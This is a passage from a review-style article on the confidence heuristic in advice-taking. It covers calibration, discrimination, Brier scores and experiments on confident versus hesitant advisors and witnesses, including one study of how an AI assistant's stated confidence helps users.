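# The confidence heuristic in advice-taking, and whether calibrated advisors win in the end

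## Confidence, accuracy and calibration in advice

Research on advice-taking, a branch of the psychology of judgment, examines how people combine other people's opinions with their own. The advice may come from a physician, a financial planner, a witness in court or, increasingly, an AI assistant. The listener often has to act before learning whether the advice was right, and can judge it by little except how confident the advisor sounds. People who take that confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy are using what psychologists call the confidence heuristic.

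When one advisor sounds sure and another admits doubt, experimental results differ on which one a listener believes, and on whether that changes once the listener has seen who was right. Some of the disagreement is about how people behave. Some of it arises because researchers measure different things and use words such as "calibrated" differently.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the evidence comes from one experimental design, the judge-advisor experiment, in which a participant (the "judge") makes an estimate, receives advice, and may then revise the estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, credit the design to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. The task is usually to estimate a number that participants can guess at but rarely know, such as the date of a historical event or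 the weight of a person in a photograph.

Researchers express the advisor's influence as the weight of advice, which is the size of the revision divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first guesses 150 pounds, hears an advisor say 170 and settles on 164, they have moved 14 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 14/20, or 0.7. The weight is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. The final estimate is a weighted average of the advice and the first guess, here 0.7 × 170 + 0.3 × 150 = 164. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the usual average weight of advice between 0.2 and 0.3, so people typically give their own first guess two to four times as much weight as the advisor's.

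The weight people give advice can fall outside that range. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) showed participants head-and-shoulders photographs of ten people and asked them to spread their belief about each person's weight over fourteen ten-pound bands, from 90 to 230 pounds. Each participant then read which band the advisor favoured and, for the first five photographs, how confident the advisor was. Better guesses raised the chance of winning $100. The average weight of advice was 0.71, plausibly because the experimenters had told participants that the advisor had seen a full-body photograph and so knew more than they did.

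The measure has some known weaknesses. An average of 0.3 can come from ten people who each move 30% of the way, or from three who adopt the advice and seven who ignore it. Himmelstein and Budescu's model therefore treats declining, adopting and compromising as separate choices. Schultze and colleagues found in six experiments that people give little weight to advice very close to their first estimate or very far from it, but that close advice still makes them surer of that estimate. Sah and colleagues used absolute values in the formula, which hides the direction of a revision, so a participant who moves away from the advice, from 150 to 136 pounds, would also score 0.7.

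Following advice is also different from thinking well of the advisor. Credibility is how competent and trustworthy listeners consider an advisor to be, and Sah and colleagues measured it with six statements, including "I trusted my advisor" and "My advisor was competent". These ratings correlated with the weight of advice at 0.44 in their first study and 0.20 in their second. An advisor can therefore lose credibility with listeners who still follow the advice, and two experiments that seem to contradict each other may have measured different things.

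### Confidence, accuracy and overconfidence

Confidence is how sure an advisor claims or appears to be. Advisors may express it as a percentage, a word such as "probably", or a firm tone of voice. It may differ from how sure they privately are. Advisors can have a financial incentive to sound surer than they are because, as Sah and colleagues point out, many professional advisors are paid when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

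Accuracy is how often, or how closely, the advice turns out right. Advice can be accurate even when the advisor has little confidence in it. Sah and colleagues give the example of an advisor who guesses 151 pounds for a person who weighs 152, but claims to be only 30% sure of being within five pounds.

In many earlier experiments, advisors expressed the confidence they felt, and the more confident ones were often more accurate. Following them was therefore reasonable, so the results could not show whether listeners were using a crude shortcut or making a sensible inference. Sah and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the advisors. Some claimed about 95% confidence and others about 30%, and at each level some gave correct advice while others were off by two to four bands. Because confidence was unrelated to accuracy, any extra influence of the confident advisors had to come from the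 confidence itself.

An advisor is calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that claims made at 80% come true 80% of the time and claims made at 60% come true 60% of the time. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to better decision-making, uses the same definition. Calibration is a property of a record of claims, and a single outcome is weak evidence of it. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, because one in five such days should be dry.

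An overconfident advisor expresses more confidence than accuracy justifies. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists call overconfidence. A student who believes she answered five quiz questions correctly when she answered three has overestimated her score. If she believes she came top when half the class did better, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are true. For example, when people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, the range contains the right answer less than half the time. Overprecision is the closest of the three to what a listener sees in an overconfident advisor, but Moore and Healy studied what people believe, and a listener has only what the advisor expresses.

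Two advisors can be equally accurate but differ in calibration. Suppose they give the same answers to ten yes-or-no questions, seven of which are right, and differ only in how confident they say they are.

| Questions | Answers that were right | Calibrated advisor's confidence | Overconfident advisor's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 6 to 10 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 90% |
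| All ten | 7 of 10 | 70% on average | 95% on average |

The two advisors are equally accurate. The calibrated advisor's claims came true exactly as often as stated, while the overconfident advisor's average stated confidence was 25 percentage points higher than the share of claims that came true. Real records are messier, and ten questions are too few to judge an advisor's accuracy reliably. An advisor who is right 70% of the time in the long run will get five or fewer right in about 15% of sets of ten.

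### Discrimination

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and almost useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning will be calibrated over the years, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call such a person a base rate judge, the base rate being the overall frequency of an event.

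The base rate judge lacks discrimination, which is how well an advisor's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers the advisor uses. Forecasters also call it resolution, and psychologists often call it metacognitive sensitivity. One measure is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help the listener decide which answers to trust, and 1 means that it separates right from wrong perfectly. Both advisors in the table score 0.62. The overconfident advisor inflated every figure but kept the order, so a listener who has learned to read "100%" as 80% and "90%" as 60% gets the same information from either advisor.

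An overconfident advisor's confidence can still distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a person who answers general-knowledge questions and is right 60% of the time. She gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her confidence averages 86%, so she is heavily overconfident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could discard all her mistakes. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give a more extreme example, with 100% confidence in right answers and 99% in wrong ones.

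The Brier score, a standard grade for probability forecasts, brings calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, and for seven right out of ten it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. When the answers are grouped by stated confidence, miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. The overconfident advisor's gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, so the miscalibration is (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, here 0.01 for both advisors. The table below adds a base-rate advisor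 who gives the same ten answers and says "70%" every time.

| Advisor | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.21 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Overconfident | 0.21 | 0.065 | 0.01 | 0.265 |
| Base-rate | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The base-rate advisor beats the overconfident one on this score, although the overconfident one gives more help in deciding which answers to trust. The score takes every stated probability at face value. That is fair to a listener who has no record of the advisor's accuracy and must take "100%" to mean 100%, but a listener who knows the record can correct the overconfident advisor's numbers. Correction can't help with the base-rate advisor, because a constant 70% doesn't distinguish one answer from another. It does accurately reflect how good the advisor is overall, which matters when choosing between advisors.

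*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested how much an advisor's discrimination, or how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, helps the person taking the advice. In the study, 110 people judged which of four colours was most common among moving dots, first alone and then with an AI assistant's answer and stated confidence. Four versions of the assistant were each right 66% of the time and differed only in discrimination. Participants reached 67% accuracy with the version at 0.5 and 78% with the version at 0.99. A fifth version was right only 55% of the time but had discrimination of 0.99, and its users also reached 78%. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but the trend across the four versions was strong. Participants saw the correct answer after each of the 100 trials, so they could learn how to interpret the assistant's confidence. Many people taking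 advice outside the laboratory don't get that feedback.

### A looser use of "calibrated"

Several psychology papers on advisors and witnesses use "calibrated" for something nearer to discrimination. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), describe good calibration as "being confident when right and unconfident when wrong". Sah and colleagues follow this usage. One of their "well-calibrated" advisors claimed about 30% confidence and was wrong on all five photographs in the phase with feedback. In the strict sense, this advisor was overconfident by about 30 points. The advisor also showed no discrimination, because there were no right answers to distinguish from the wrong ones.

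The loose sense also lets researchers call an advisor calibrated on very little evidence. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, an article on how preschoolers weigh testimony, describes an experiment in which two witnesses each made one correct statement and one incorrect one. The witness who was confident both times counted as less well calibrated than the one who hesitated over the mistake. Two statements without percentages can show whether a witness hesitated over the mistake, but they cannot establish calibration in the strict sense. Conversely, the base-rate advisor, who always says "70%" and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated in the strict sense but not in the loose one. When one of these papers reports that listeners favour calibrated advisors, those advisors are usually ones who hesitated over the answers they got wrong. The finding does not show whether listeners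 would notice that an advisor's 90% claims come true only 70% of the time.

### Three positions

Some researchers hold that listeners believe and choose the advisor who sounds surer, even when the confidence is unearned. Others hold that listeners presume confidence is justified until they see evidence against it (the presumption of calibration), and that overconfident advisors lose credibility once listeners can compare confidence with accuracy (the calibration hypothesis). A third group holds that listeners object to advisors who seem unsure of themselves but accept uncertainty in the advice itself, so an advisor can confidently say there is a 60% chance of something and keep listeners' trust.

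## The case that confident advisors are believed and chosen

Some researchers argue that people who cannot see an advisor's track record rely on the advisor's confidence instead. If so, people should be more likely to believe and choose the more confident of two equally accurate advisors.

### Two advisors who are right equally often

The central evidence comes from Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), which tested an earlier suggestion by Yates and colleagues that people prefer forecasters who give extreme probabilities. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise in value. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three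 experiments.

According to Wake Forest University's press release about the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisors assessed 24 stocks and predicted the same number correctly, but two thirds of the participants said they would rather hire the overconfident one. The paper appeared three years later, so the two-thirds figure may not match the result of any one of its experiments.

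Like the overconfident advisor in the ten-question example, the extreme advisor is more confident than the calibrated one but no more accurate. If a stock rises, an advisor who gave it a 70% chance of rising and one who gave it 95% both predicted the direction correctly. An investor who took those numbers literally would do worse with the extreme advisor, because they would invest more in each tip than its real chances justified.

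In Price and Stone's second and third experiments, the advisors' confidence also affected how knowledgeable participants thought they were. In the third, it affected how many calls participants thought each advisor had got right. This is more surprising, because correct calls can be counted and the extreme advisor had made no more of them. Both impressions were related to which advisor participants preferred. Price and Stone's model therefore assumes that listeners credit a more confident advisor with more knowledge and more correct calls, and choose accordingly.

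The last step in that chain rests on a correlation. Participants who already liked the extreme advisor may have credited that advisor with more right answers, which would reverse the order of events. Sah and colleagues raise another possibility, drawn from work by Keren and Teigen. When the question is whether something will happen, extreme probabilities distinguish more sharply between the likely and the unlikely, and people may like that sharpness for its own sake. The preference remains under either explanation, but its cause is open to doubt.

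The effort of checking accuracy may also have mattered. With 24 stocks and two advisors, a participant had to check 48 forecasts against the outcomes to compare confidence with accuracy. Sah and colleagues suspect that this was harder than the same comparison in later experiments with witnesses, where listeners did punish overconfidence. If so, Price and Stone's result applies best to listeners who have some information about accuracy but would have to work to use it, a common situation for people with financial advisors.

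*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) reviews several other studies that point the same way. Confident candidates in simulated job interviews were more persuasive than modest ones. Groups gave disproportionate weight to their most confident member even when that member was wrong. An experiment on questions with demonstrably right answers compared five possible influences on whether people used advice, and only the advisor's confidence predicted it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) add that people are more likely to choose advisors who give more precise estimates. They also note that some advisors may knowingly exaggerate because they expect to benefit, a motive that matters most where advisors compete to sell advice.

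### A shortcut or a sensible inference

A listener who trusts the more confident advisor may be using confidence as a mental shortcut, responding to how the advice is delivered without considering whether it is good. Or the listener may reason, more deliberately, that a confident advisor is probably an accurate one. Sah and colleagues use "confidence heuristic" to mean the shortcut, and contrast it with the deliberate process.

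Deliberately relying on confidence makes sense because people who know more are usually surer. Suppose half of all advisors are well informed, and that 80% of the informed ones sound sure but only 20% of the uninformed ones do. Among 100 advisors, 40 informed and 10 uninformed ones will sound sure, so a listener who picks a sure-sounding advisor gets an informed one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick. If the uninformed advisors learn to sound sure as often as the informed ones, the same reasoning gets the listener an informed advisor only half the time, which is no better than a random pick.

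In 1995, nine years before Price and Stone's paper, Thomas and McFadyen treated the confidence heuristic as a solution to a game in which two people want the same outcome but have different information about how to reach it. They showed mathematically that if speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, following the more confident speaker lets the pair share information efficiently and reach the best joint decision. Pulford and colleagues, who build on this work, say that Price and Stone used the same name without knowing of the earlier definition.

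Pulford and colleagues illustrate this with two friends choosing between two restaurants. One has heard from her sister that the Thai place is much better, and the other knows nothing about either. Even if she never mentions her sister, he can infer from her firmness that she has some reason for her choice, and he does well to go along with it. By contrast, a used-car dealer's confident promise that a car has five good years left is poor evidence. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but wants the sale whatever the state of the car.

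The inference and shortcut explanations predict the same behaviour when a listener knows nothing about an advisor's accuracy. Once the listener has that information, someone making an inference should revise it, while someone using a shortcut may carry on as before. If people favour confident advisors because they aren't thinking, those who enjoy thinking should also show less of this preference. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested the opposite. Students who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much people engage in and enjoy thinking, favoured the extreme advisor more. So did those who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, which includes a readiness to defer to established authority. The need for cognition result fits poorly with the shortcut explanation, but the authoritarianism result could fit either.

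The two explanations can both be true. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "heuristic" in 1957, used it to mean a rule of thumb that usually works but isn't guaranteed to. People may have learned to trust confidence because it was often justified, and may then apply the rule without thinking to advisors whose confidence is unjustified.

### When following the surer person is the right policy

Pulford and colleagues tested the confidence heuristic in conditions where it should work. They gave pairs of people a shared goal and a chance to win money, but gave only one person in each pair good information. They then looked at whether the informed partner was more confident and whether the other followed.

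In the first experiment, 56 undergraduates worked in pairs. Partners saw the same nine photographs of suspects, and each had their own composite picture, of the kind police make from a witness's description, to match to one of the photographs. On 16 of the 23 trials, one partner's composite closely resembled one suspect, while the other's resembled nobody in particular. Partners could talk for two minutes but could not see each other's composites. Each then chose privately. They earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose different faces.

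The second experiment, with 82 students, replaced the faces with geometric shapes. Partners had to say which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. One partner's third shape was close in size to one of the two options, and the other's was midway between them. Neither knew that their third shapes differed, so the less informed partner had not been told to expect better information from the other. The third experiment used the same shapes with 78 students, who talked either face to face or by instant message from separate rooms.

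| Experiment | Task | Average confidence, strong evidence | Average confidence, weak evidence | Pair agreed on the answer the strong evidence favoured | Pair agreed on another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faces | 70% | 57% | 61% of trials | 32% of trials |
| 2 | Shapes | 84% | 68% | 86% of trials | 8% of trials |
| 3 | Shapes, in person or by message | 82% | 71% | 85% of trials | 10% of trials |

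The better-informed partner was more confident in all three experiments and usually prevailed. In a pilot study, people working alone with the weak composites picked the target face 7% of the time. After talking to a better-informed partner, participants with the same composites picked it 60% of the time. One exchange shows how confidence could have settled the choice. A participant put their confidence at "near 75 to 80", and the partner replied, "That's a lot higher than me, so let's go 7."

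Following the surer partner was a good policy because it nearly doubles what the pair would earn by acting independently. In the pilot for the shapes task, people with strong evidence chose the right shape 90.5% of the time and people with weak evidence 53% of the time, close to guessing. If the less informed partner always follows the better informed one, both earn 40p on 90.5% of trials and 20p on the rest, an average of 38.1p. If the better informed partner always gives way instead, the average falls to 30.6p. If each ignores the other, they often disagree and earn nothing, and the average is about 20p.

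This works even though the participants were poorly calibrated. In the same pilot, people with weak evidence were about 74% confident on average but right only 53% of the time, while people with strong evidence were about 86% confident and right 90.5% of the time. Those with weak evidence were overconfident by about 20 points, but they were still less confident than those with strong evidence. A pair deciding whom to follow only needs the better-informed partner to be the more confident one, just as discrimination in a single advisor depends only on the order of confidence. However, the difference in confidence has to be clear. In the first experiment, the better-informed partner seemed noticeably less persuasive when the likely gap was below about 25 points.

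Persuasion depended mostly on words and timing. Pairs who exchanged messages did as well as pairs who could see and hear each other. Their message conversations were short and rarely mentioned confidence. The partner with strong evidence proposed an answer first on 73% of trials, compared with 27% for the partner with weak evidence, and people who proposed answers first more often were also more persuasive (correlations of about 0.4). Speaking first without proposing an answer did not help, and was often a sign of doubt, as in "So which one do you think?"

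It is also easy to answer quickly without good evidence. Participants who proposed an answer first tended to be more persuasive, whether their evidence was weak or strong. In the third experiment, people with weak evidence were more persuasive if they scored high on dominance and low on openness, but neither trait made a difference when the evidence was strong. So even when partners shared a goal and had nothing to gain from bluffing, a forceful person with weak evidence could sometimes persuade the other.

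Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence and let confidence follow from it, and participants rated their confidence only after they had talked. The effect of confidence on persuasion is therefore inferred, although the shapes task gave partners little else to go on. The experimenters also did not ask for a first choice before the conversation, so they had to estimate persuasion from agreement. In the pilot, people working alone picked the wrong face on about a quarter of the trials with strong facial evidence. So some of the 32% of trials counted as wins for the less informed partner in the first experiment were probably mistakes the better informed partner would have made anyway.

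Pulford and colleagues also describe earlier work by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs judged differences in visual contrast. The pairs had to communicate to improve their joint decisions, but they did not need feedback on who had been right. This strengthens the case for following confidence when people share a goal. Pulford and colleagues say the effect of partly competing interests still needs to be studied.

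### Overconfident people in groups

In the shapes and faces experiments, confident people usually had good reason to be confident. In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) studied people who had less reason than they thought, and asked why overplacement, or overrating oneself relative to others, is so common. Earlier work had explained it by the wish to think well of oneself. Anderson and colleagues proposed that it is also common because it helps people gain status in their groups.

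Anderson and colleagues ran six studies on overconfidence and status. The first three found that overconfidence led to higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups, some naturally occurring and some set up as experiments. The last two measured and manipulated people's desire for status, and found that this desire made them more overconfident. People who want status in a group therefore come to overrate themselves, which the group rewards with status.

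The fourth study examined how overconfidence influences observers, who can't see a person's private beliefs. It used a lens analysis, which identifies the visible behaviours that go with a trait and the ones observers use to form an impression. Overconfident people behaved in characteristic ways that made them look competent. Pulford and colleagues' recordings suggest that proposing an answer first could have this effect, since the whole group can see it and it persuades people whether or not the answer rests on good evidence.

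An advisor can benefit from overconfidence without intending to deceive anyone. People who sincerely overrate themselves will act like people who know what they are doing, and listeners who look for signs of insincerity will find none. But the 2012 findings concern status, which is a broader reward than having one's advice followed. The groups also gave their members little chance to find out who was really able, as Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) point out. Their paper, *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, examines what happens to overconfident people when their real ability comes to light.

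### Certainty in the witness box

Judging whether to believe a speaker is especially hard for jurors, who must assess a stranger's account of an event they did not see and usually finish the trial without learning whether they were right. A witness's certainty is one of the few things they can observe directly. If they presume that witnesses are calibrated, the more certain witness starts with an advantage.

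The conditions that made confidence a good guide in Pulford and colleagues' experiments hold only partly in court. A witness may sincerely want the jury to reach the truth, so conflicting interests need not be the problem, as they are with the car dealer. The problem is that witnesses' confidence may not match what they know, and eyewitnesses are frequently overconfident. Sah and colleagues list a number of studies, several of them on eyewitness identification, that found only a weak relation between confidence and accuracy, and others that found none. A juror can't tell from an honest witness's certainty alone whether the witness is mistaken.

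### Listeners who distrust high confidence

Most of this evidence describes an average listener. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that one kind of listener does the reverse. They measured how reflective people were with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The obvious price for the ball is ten cents, but the correct price is five.

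People who did poorly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise, as the confidence heuristic predicts. People who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, and thought moderately confident advisors were more expert. This held whether participants rated a single forecaster or chose between forecasters, and the research covered financial advice, product performance and sports results. The difference disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome was close to certain. For example, a reflective listener might distrust a forecaster who is 95% sure of the winner in an even match, but accept the same figure when a champion plays a beginner.

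The finding seems at odds with Price and Stone's result that students who enjoyed thinking were more inclined to favour the extreme advisor. The difference may come from the scales used. Need for cognition measures whether people say they like to think hard, while the Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether they catch themselves making an easy mistake. Someone can enjoy a problem and still accept the first answer that comes to mind. But the two sets of experiments also used different advisors and forecasts, so this explanation is uncertain.

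Palmeira and Heath found a second cue that can work against confidence. When an advisor made several predictions, participants thought the advisor more expert if the confidence varied from one prediction to the next. An advisor could look more expert by lowering average confidence and increasing its spread. For example, an advisor who says 95%, 60%, 90% and 55% averages 75%, well below one who says 90% every time, but seems to know which predictions are safe. An advisor with good discrimination would show varied confidence, but one who varied the numbers at random could make the same impression.

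Variability may also have helped the extreme advisor in the stock experiments. Probabilities that run from 5% to 95% vary far more than ones that run from 30% to 70%, so some of the apparent preference for confidence could have been a preference for an advisor who seemed able to tell one stock from another.

These results rule out the claim that more confidence always makes an advisor seem more expert. They are weaker evidence against the claim that listeners judge advisors by their confidence. Reflective listeners also inferred expertise from the forecaster's confidence, but they reached different conclusions because they considered how predictable the outcome could be. They favoured moderately confident advisors, who were still far from admitting ignorance. When a question has a settled answer that the listener doesn't know, as with many questions put to a doctor or a reference book, high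 confidence is plausible, and even reflective listeners have no reason to hold it against the advisor. The confident advisor's advantage is weakest when listeners are reflective and outcomes are uncertain. Yet stock prices are very hard to predict, and two thirds of the students in the Wake Forest account still wanted to hire the overconfident advisor.

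## The case that a confident error costs more credibility than a hesitant one

Price and Stone's students could spot the extreme advisor's overconfidence only by checking a long list of forecasts. Overconfidence can be easier to spot when an advisor says something with complete certainty and it turns out to be false. Psychologists who study mock testimony find that such an error damages a confident speaker's credibility more than a hesitant speaker's. Their experiments are the main evidence for the calibration hypothesis.

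### One mistake in the witness box

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues reported two such experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The key prosecution witness was either certain of the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made a mistake, putting the thief's departure from the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim did.

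Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony contained no mistake, but less credible when it did. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, adds that an uncertain witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none. Only about a dozen students read each version, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference in verdicts.

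In the second experiment, 103 participants read the testimony of two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. Both also mentioned the weather and what they had been doing earlier that day. One witness was sure of everything, and the other was sure of everything except the earlier activity. Participants at first found the fully confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been right about the weather and wrong about the earlier activity.

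The confident witness lost more credibility, but accounts of the experiment differ on how much more. According to Jarrett, participants now found the hesitant witness more credible. Lebensfeld (2022) says the two ended up about equally credible in a master's thesis that reviews this work, *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*. In both accounts, the confident witness lost a clear advantage because of a mistake about a detail unrelated to the collision. Participants seem to have taken the mistake as information about the witness and therefore doubted the rest of the testimony. Tenney and colleagues compared it to a clock that strikes thirteen, which makes people doubt the other twelve strokes.

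### The presumption of calibration

Participants may have warmed to a witness who admitted any doubt at all. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) tested this in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* by adding versions in which the hesitant witness was right about the detail they doubted and wrong about one they were sure of. They concluded that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants found credible. Participants found the hesitant witness more credible than the fully confident one when the hesitant witness had doubted the detail that proved wrong.

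MacCoun and colleagues attribute these results to what they call the presumption of calibration. Listeners with no other evidence assume that people are good judges of what they know, so they find the more confident speaker more credible. Once listeners can compare a speaker's confidence with the facts, they drop the assumption and judge the speaker by how well the two match.

Sah and colleagues note that the initial presumption could itself be an effortless shortcut, like the confidence heuristic. The two accounts differ on what listeners do with evidence about accuracy. On this point, the witness experiments conflict with Price and Stone's, whose participants had such evidence and still preferred the overconfident advisor.

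Tenney extended the idea to interviews in *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge* (2011), a doctoral dissertation with five experiments. Psychologists had long disagreed about whether people make a better impression by knowing their limits or by having an inflated view of themselves. Tenney argued that an inflated view helps until observers suspect it is unfounded. In one experiment, observers valued self-knowledge and not just modesty, which also counts against the idea that listeners merely like a speaker who admits doubt.

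### What a confident error tells a listener

Simple probability can justify distrusting an advisor after one mistake. Suppose a listener knows that an advisor is one of two types. A calibrated advisor is right 95% of the time when 95% sure and 60% of the time when 60% sure. A bluffer is right 60% of the time, whatever confidence they claim. The listener thinks the two types are equally likely, then learns whether one of the advisor's answers was right.

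| Outcome of one answer | Chance if the advisor is calibrated | Chance if the advisor is a bluffer | Effect on the odds that the advisor is a bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at 95% | 5% | 40% | Multiplied by 8 |
| Right at 95% | 95% | 60% | Multiplied by 0.63 |
| Wrong at 60% | 40% | 40% | No change |
| Right at 60% | 60% | 60% | No change |

A bluffer is eight times as likely as a calibrated advisor to make an error at 95% confidence. If the two types are equally likely at the start, one such error moves the odds that the advisor is a bluffer from even to 8 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to 89%. An error at 60% confidence leaves the odds unchanged, because both types make that error equally often.

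It takes several successes to undo one confident error. Each correct answer given with 95% confidence multiplies the odds that the advisor is a bluffer by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. Those odds are still about 1.3 to 1 after four correct answers, but fall to about 0.8 to 1 after five, so the listener should again think the advisor more likely to be calibrated.

The same arithmetic fits what happened to the two accident witnesses. Suppose sounding sure means claiming 95% confidence and sounding doubtful means claiming 60%. Both witnesses were sure about the weather and right, which lowers the chance that either is a bluffer to 39%. The confident witness's mistake about the earlier activity then raises that witness's chance to 83%, while the hesitant witness's stays at 39%. If each then made another claim at 95%, such as which driver caused the accident, the listener should expect the confident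 witness to be right about 66% of the time and the hesitant one about 81%.

The example leaves out how often each advisor claims to be 95% sure. Bluffers probably claim it more often, and if so, the claim itself is evidence of bluffing. Suppose the bluffer says "95%" on nine answers out of ten and the calibrated advisor on five out of ten. The bluffer will then be confidently wrong on 36% of all answers and the calibrated advisor on 2.5%, so a confident error multiplies the odds that the advisor is a bluffer by 14.4 instead of 8. The bluffer will also be confidently right slightly more often, on 54% of answers compared with 47.5%. Under these assumptions, no number of confident successes would repair the advisor's reputation, and the listener would have to hear the advisor admit doubt about something.

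Real listeners do not seem to reason this way before they know any outcomes. In the car accident experiment, both witnesses were equally sure about the accident itself, yet participants initially preferred the one who had no doubts about anything. The probability example explains why that witness should lose trust after a mistake, but not why participants preferred that witness at first.

### Confidence as a commitment

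Anyone can sound sure, but Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that listeners still have a reason to heed confidence. A speaker who says "I'm certain" commits to the message and accepts a loss of reputation if it proves false. The prospect of that loss discourages people from sounding sure without good reason, which makes confident speakers more believable.

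Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, describe confidence as a trade-off for the speaker. Confident speakers are more likely to persuade, but they lose more credibility if they turn out to be wrong. Speakers who begin with "I suppose" persuade fewer people but risk little, because they have hardly made an assertion. Gestures, facial expressions and posture commit a speaker less than words do, because they are vaguer.

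Vullioud and colleagues drew three predictions from the commitment account. Confident messages should be more persuasive, which earlier research had already established. Speakers whose messages are accepted because they sound confident should lose trust when those messages prove unreliable. They should also lose more trust than speakers whose messages were accepted for some other reason.

Vullioud and colleagues tested the predictions in four experiments. In the first three, a confident advisor and an unconfident one gave participants the same advice. Participants were more likely to follow the confident advisor, but when the advice proved bad, they came to trust the unconfident one more. Since the advice was the same, the difference in trust must have come from how each advisor expressed it.

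The third and fourth experiments tested the last prediction. Participants chose between two advisors who differed in either confidence or competence, and followed the more confident or the more competent one. After the advice failed, the confident advisor lost more trust than the competent one. This fits the idea that listeners hold people accountable for how strongly they commit to a claim. But it may also fit the simpler idea that listeners are updating their beliefs. If listeners thought an advisor competent because of earlier correct answers, one failure would be a small part of a good record, whereas listeners who had only the advisor's confidence to go on would have nothing to weigh against the failure.

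Unlike the probability example, the commitment account requires speakers to expect that listeners will discover the error, remember who made the claim and be able to withdraw their trust. Otherwise, the threat to their reputation does not deter them. A stranger who gives confident directions to a traveller they will never see again risks almost nothing. Speakers also benefit immediately from sounding sure, but lose credibility only if the error is discovered.

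### Good grounds and lucky guesses

In their second experiment, with 105 participants, MacCoun and colleagues tested how listeners treat someone who has good reason to be confident but is wrong. The two accident witnesses again disagreed, but this time they misidentified a passenger in one of the cars. As before, the mistake hurt the confident witness. Participants then learned that the passenger the witnesses had named had an identical twin, who was probably the person in the car. The confident witness's ratings for credibility, likeability and honesty returned to what they had been before the mistake was revealed.

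Pozzi and Mazzarella repeated this experiment online with 108 people, and ran a second version, with 109 people, in which the witnesses were right for bad reasons. In each version, two witnesses named the same man as the passenger, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and said whose testimony they believed, first after reading the testimony, again after learning whether the identification was right, and again after learning what the witnesses had been able to see. In the first version, the passenger turned out to have an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In the second, security camera footage showed that the passenger had had his back turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face.

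| Version | What participants had learned | Confident witness's credibility | Hesitant witness's credibility | Believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong for good reasons | Testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| | Both were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| | The passenger had a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Right for bad reasons | Testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| | Both were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
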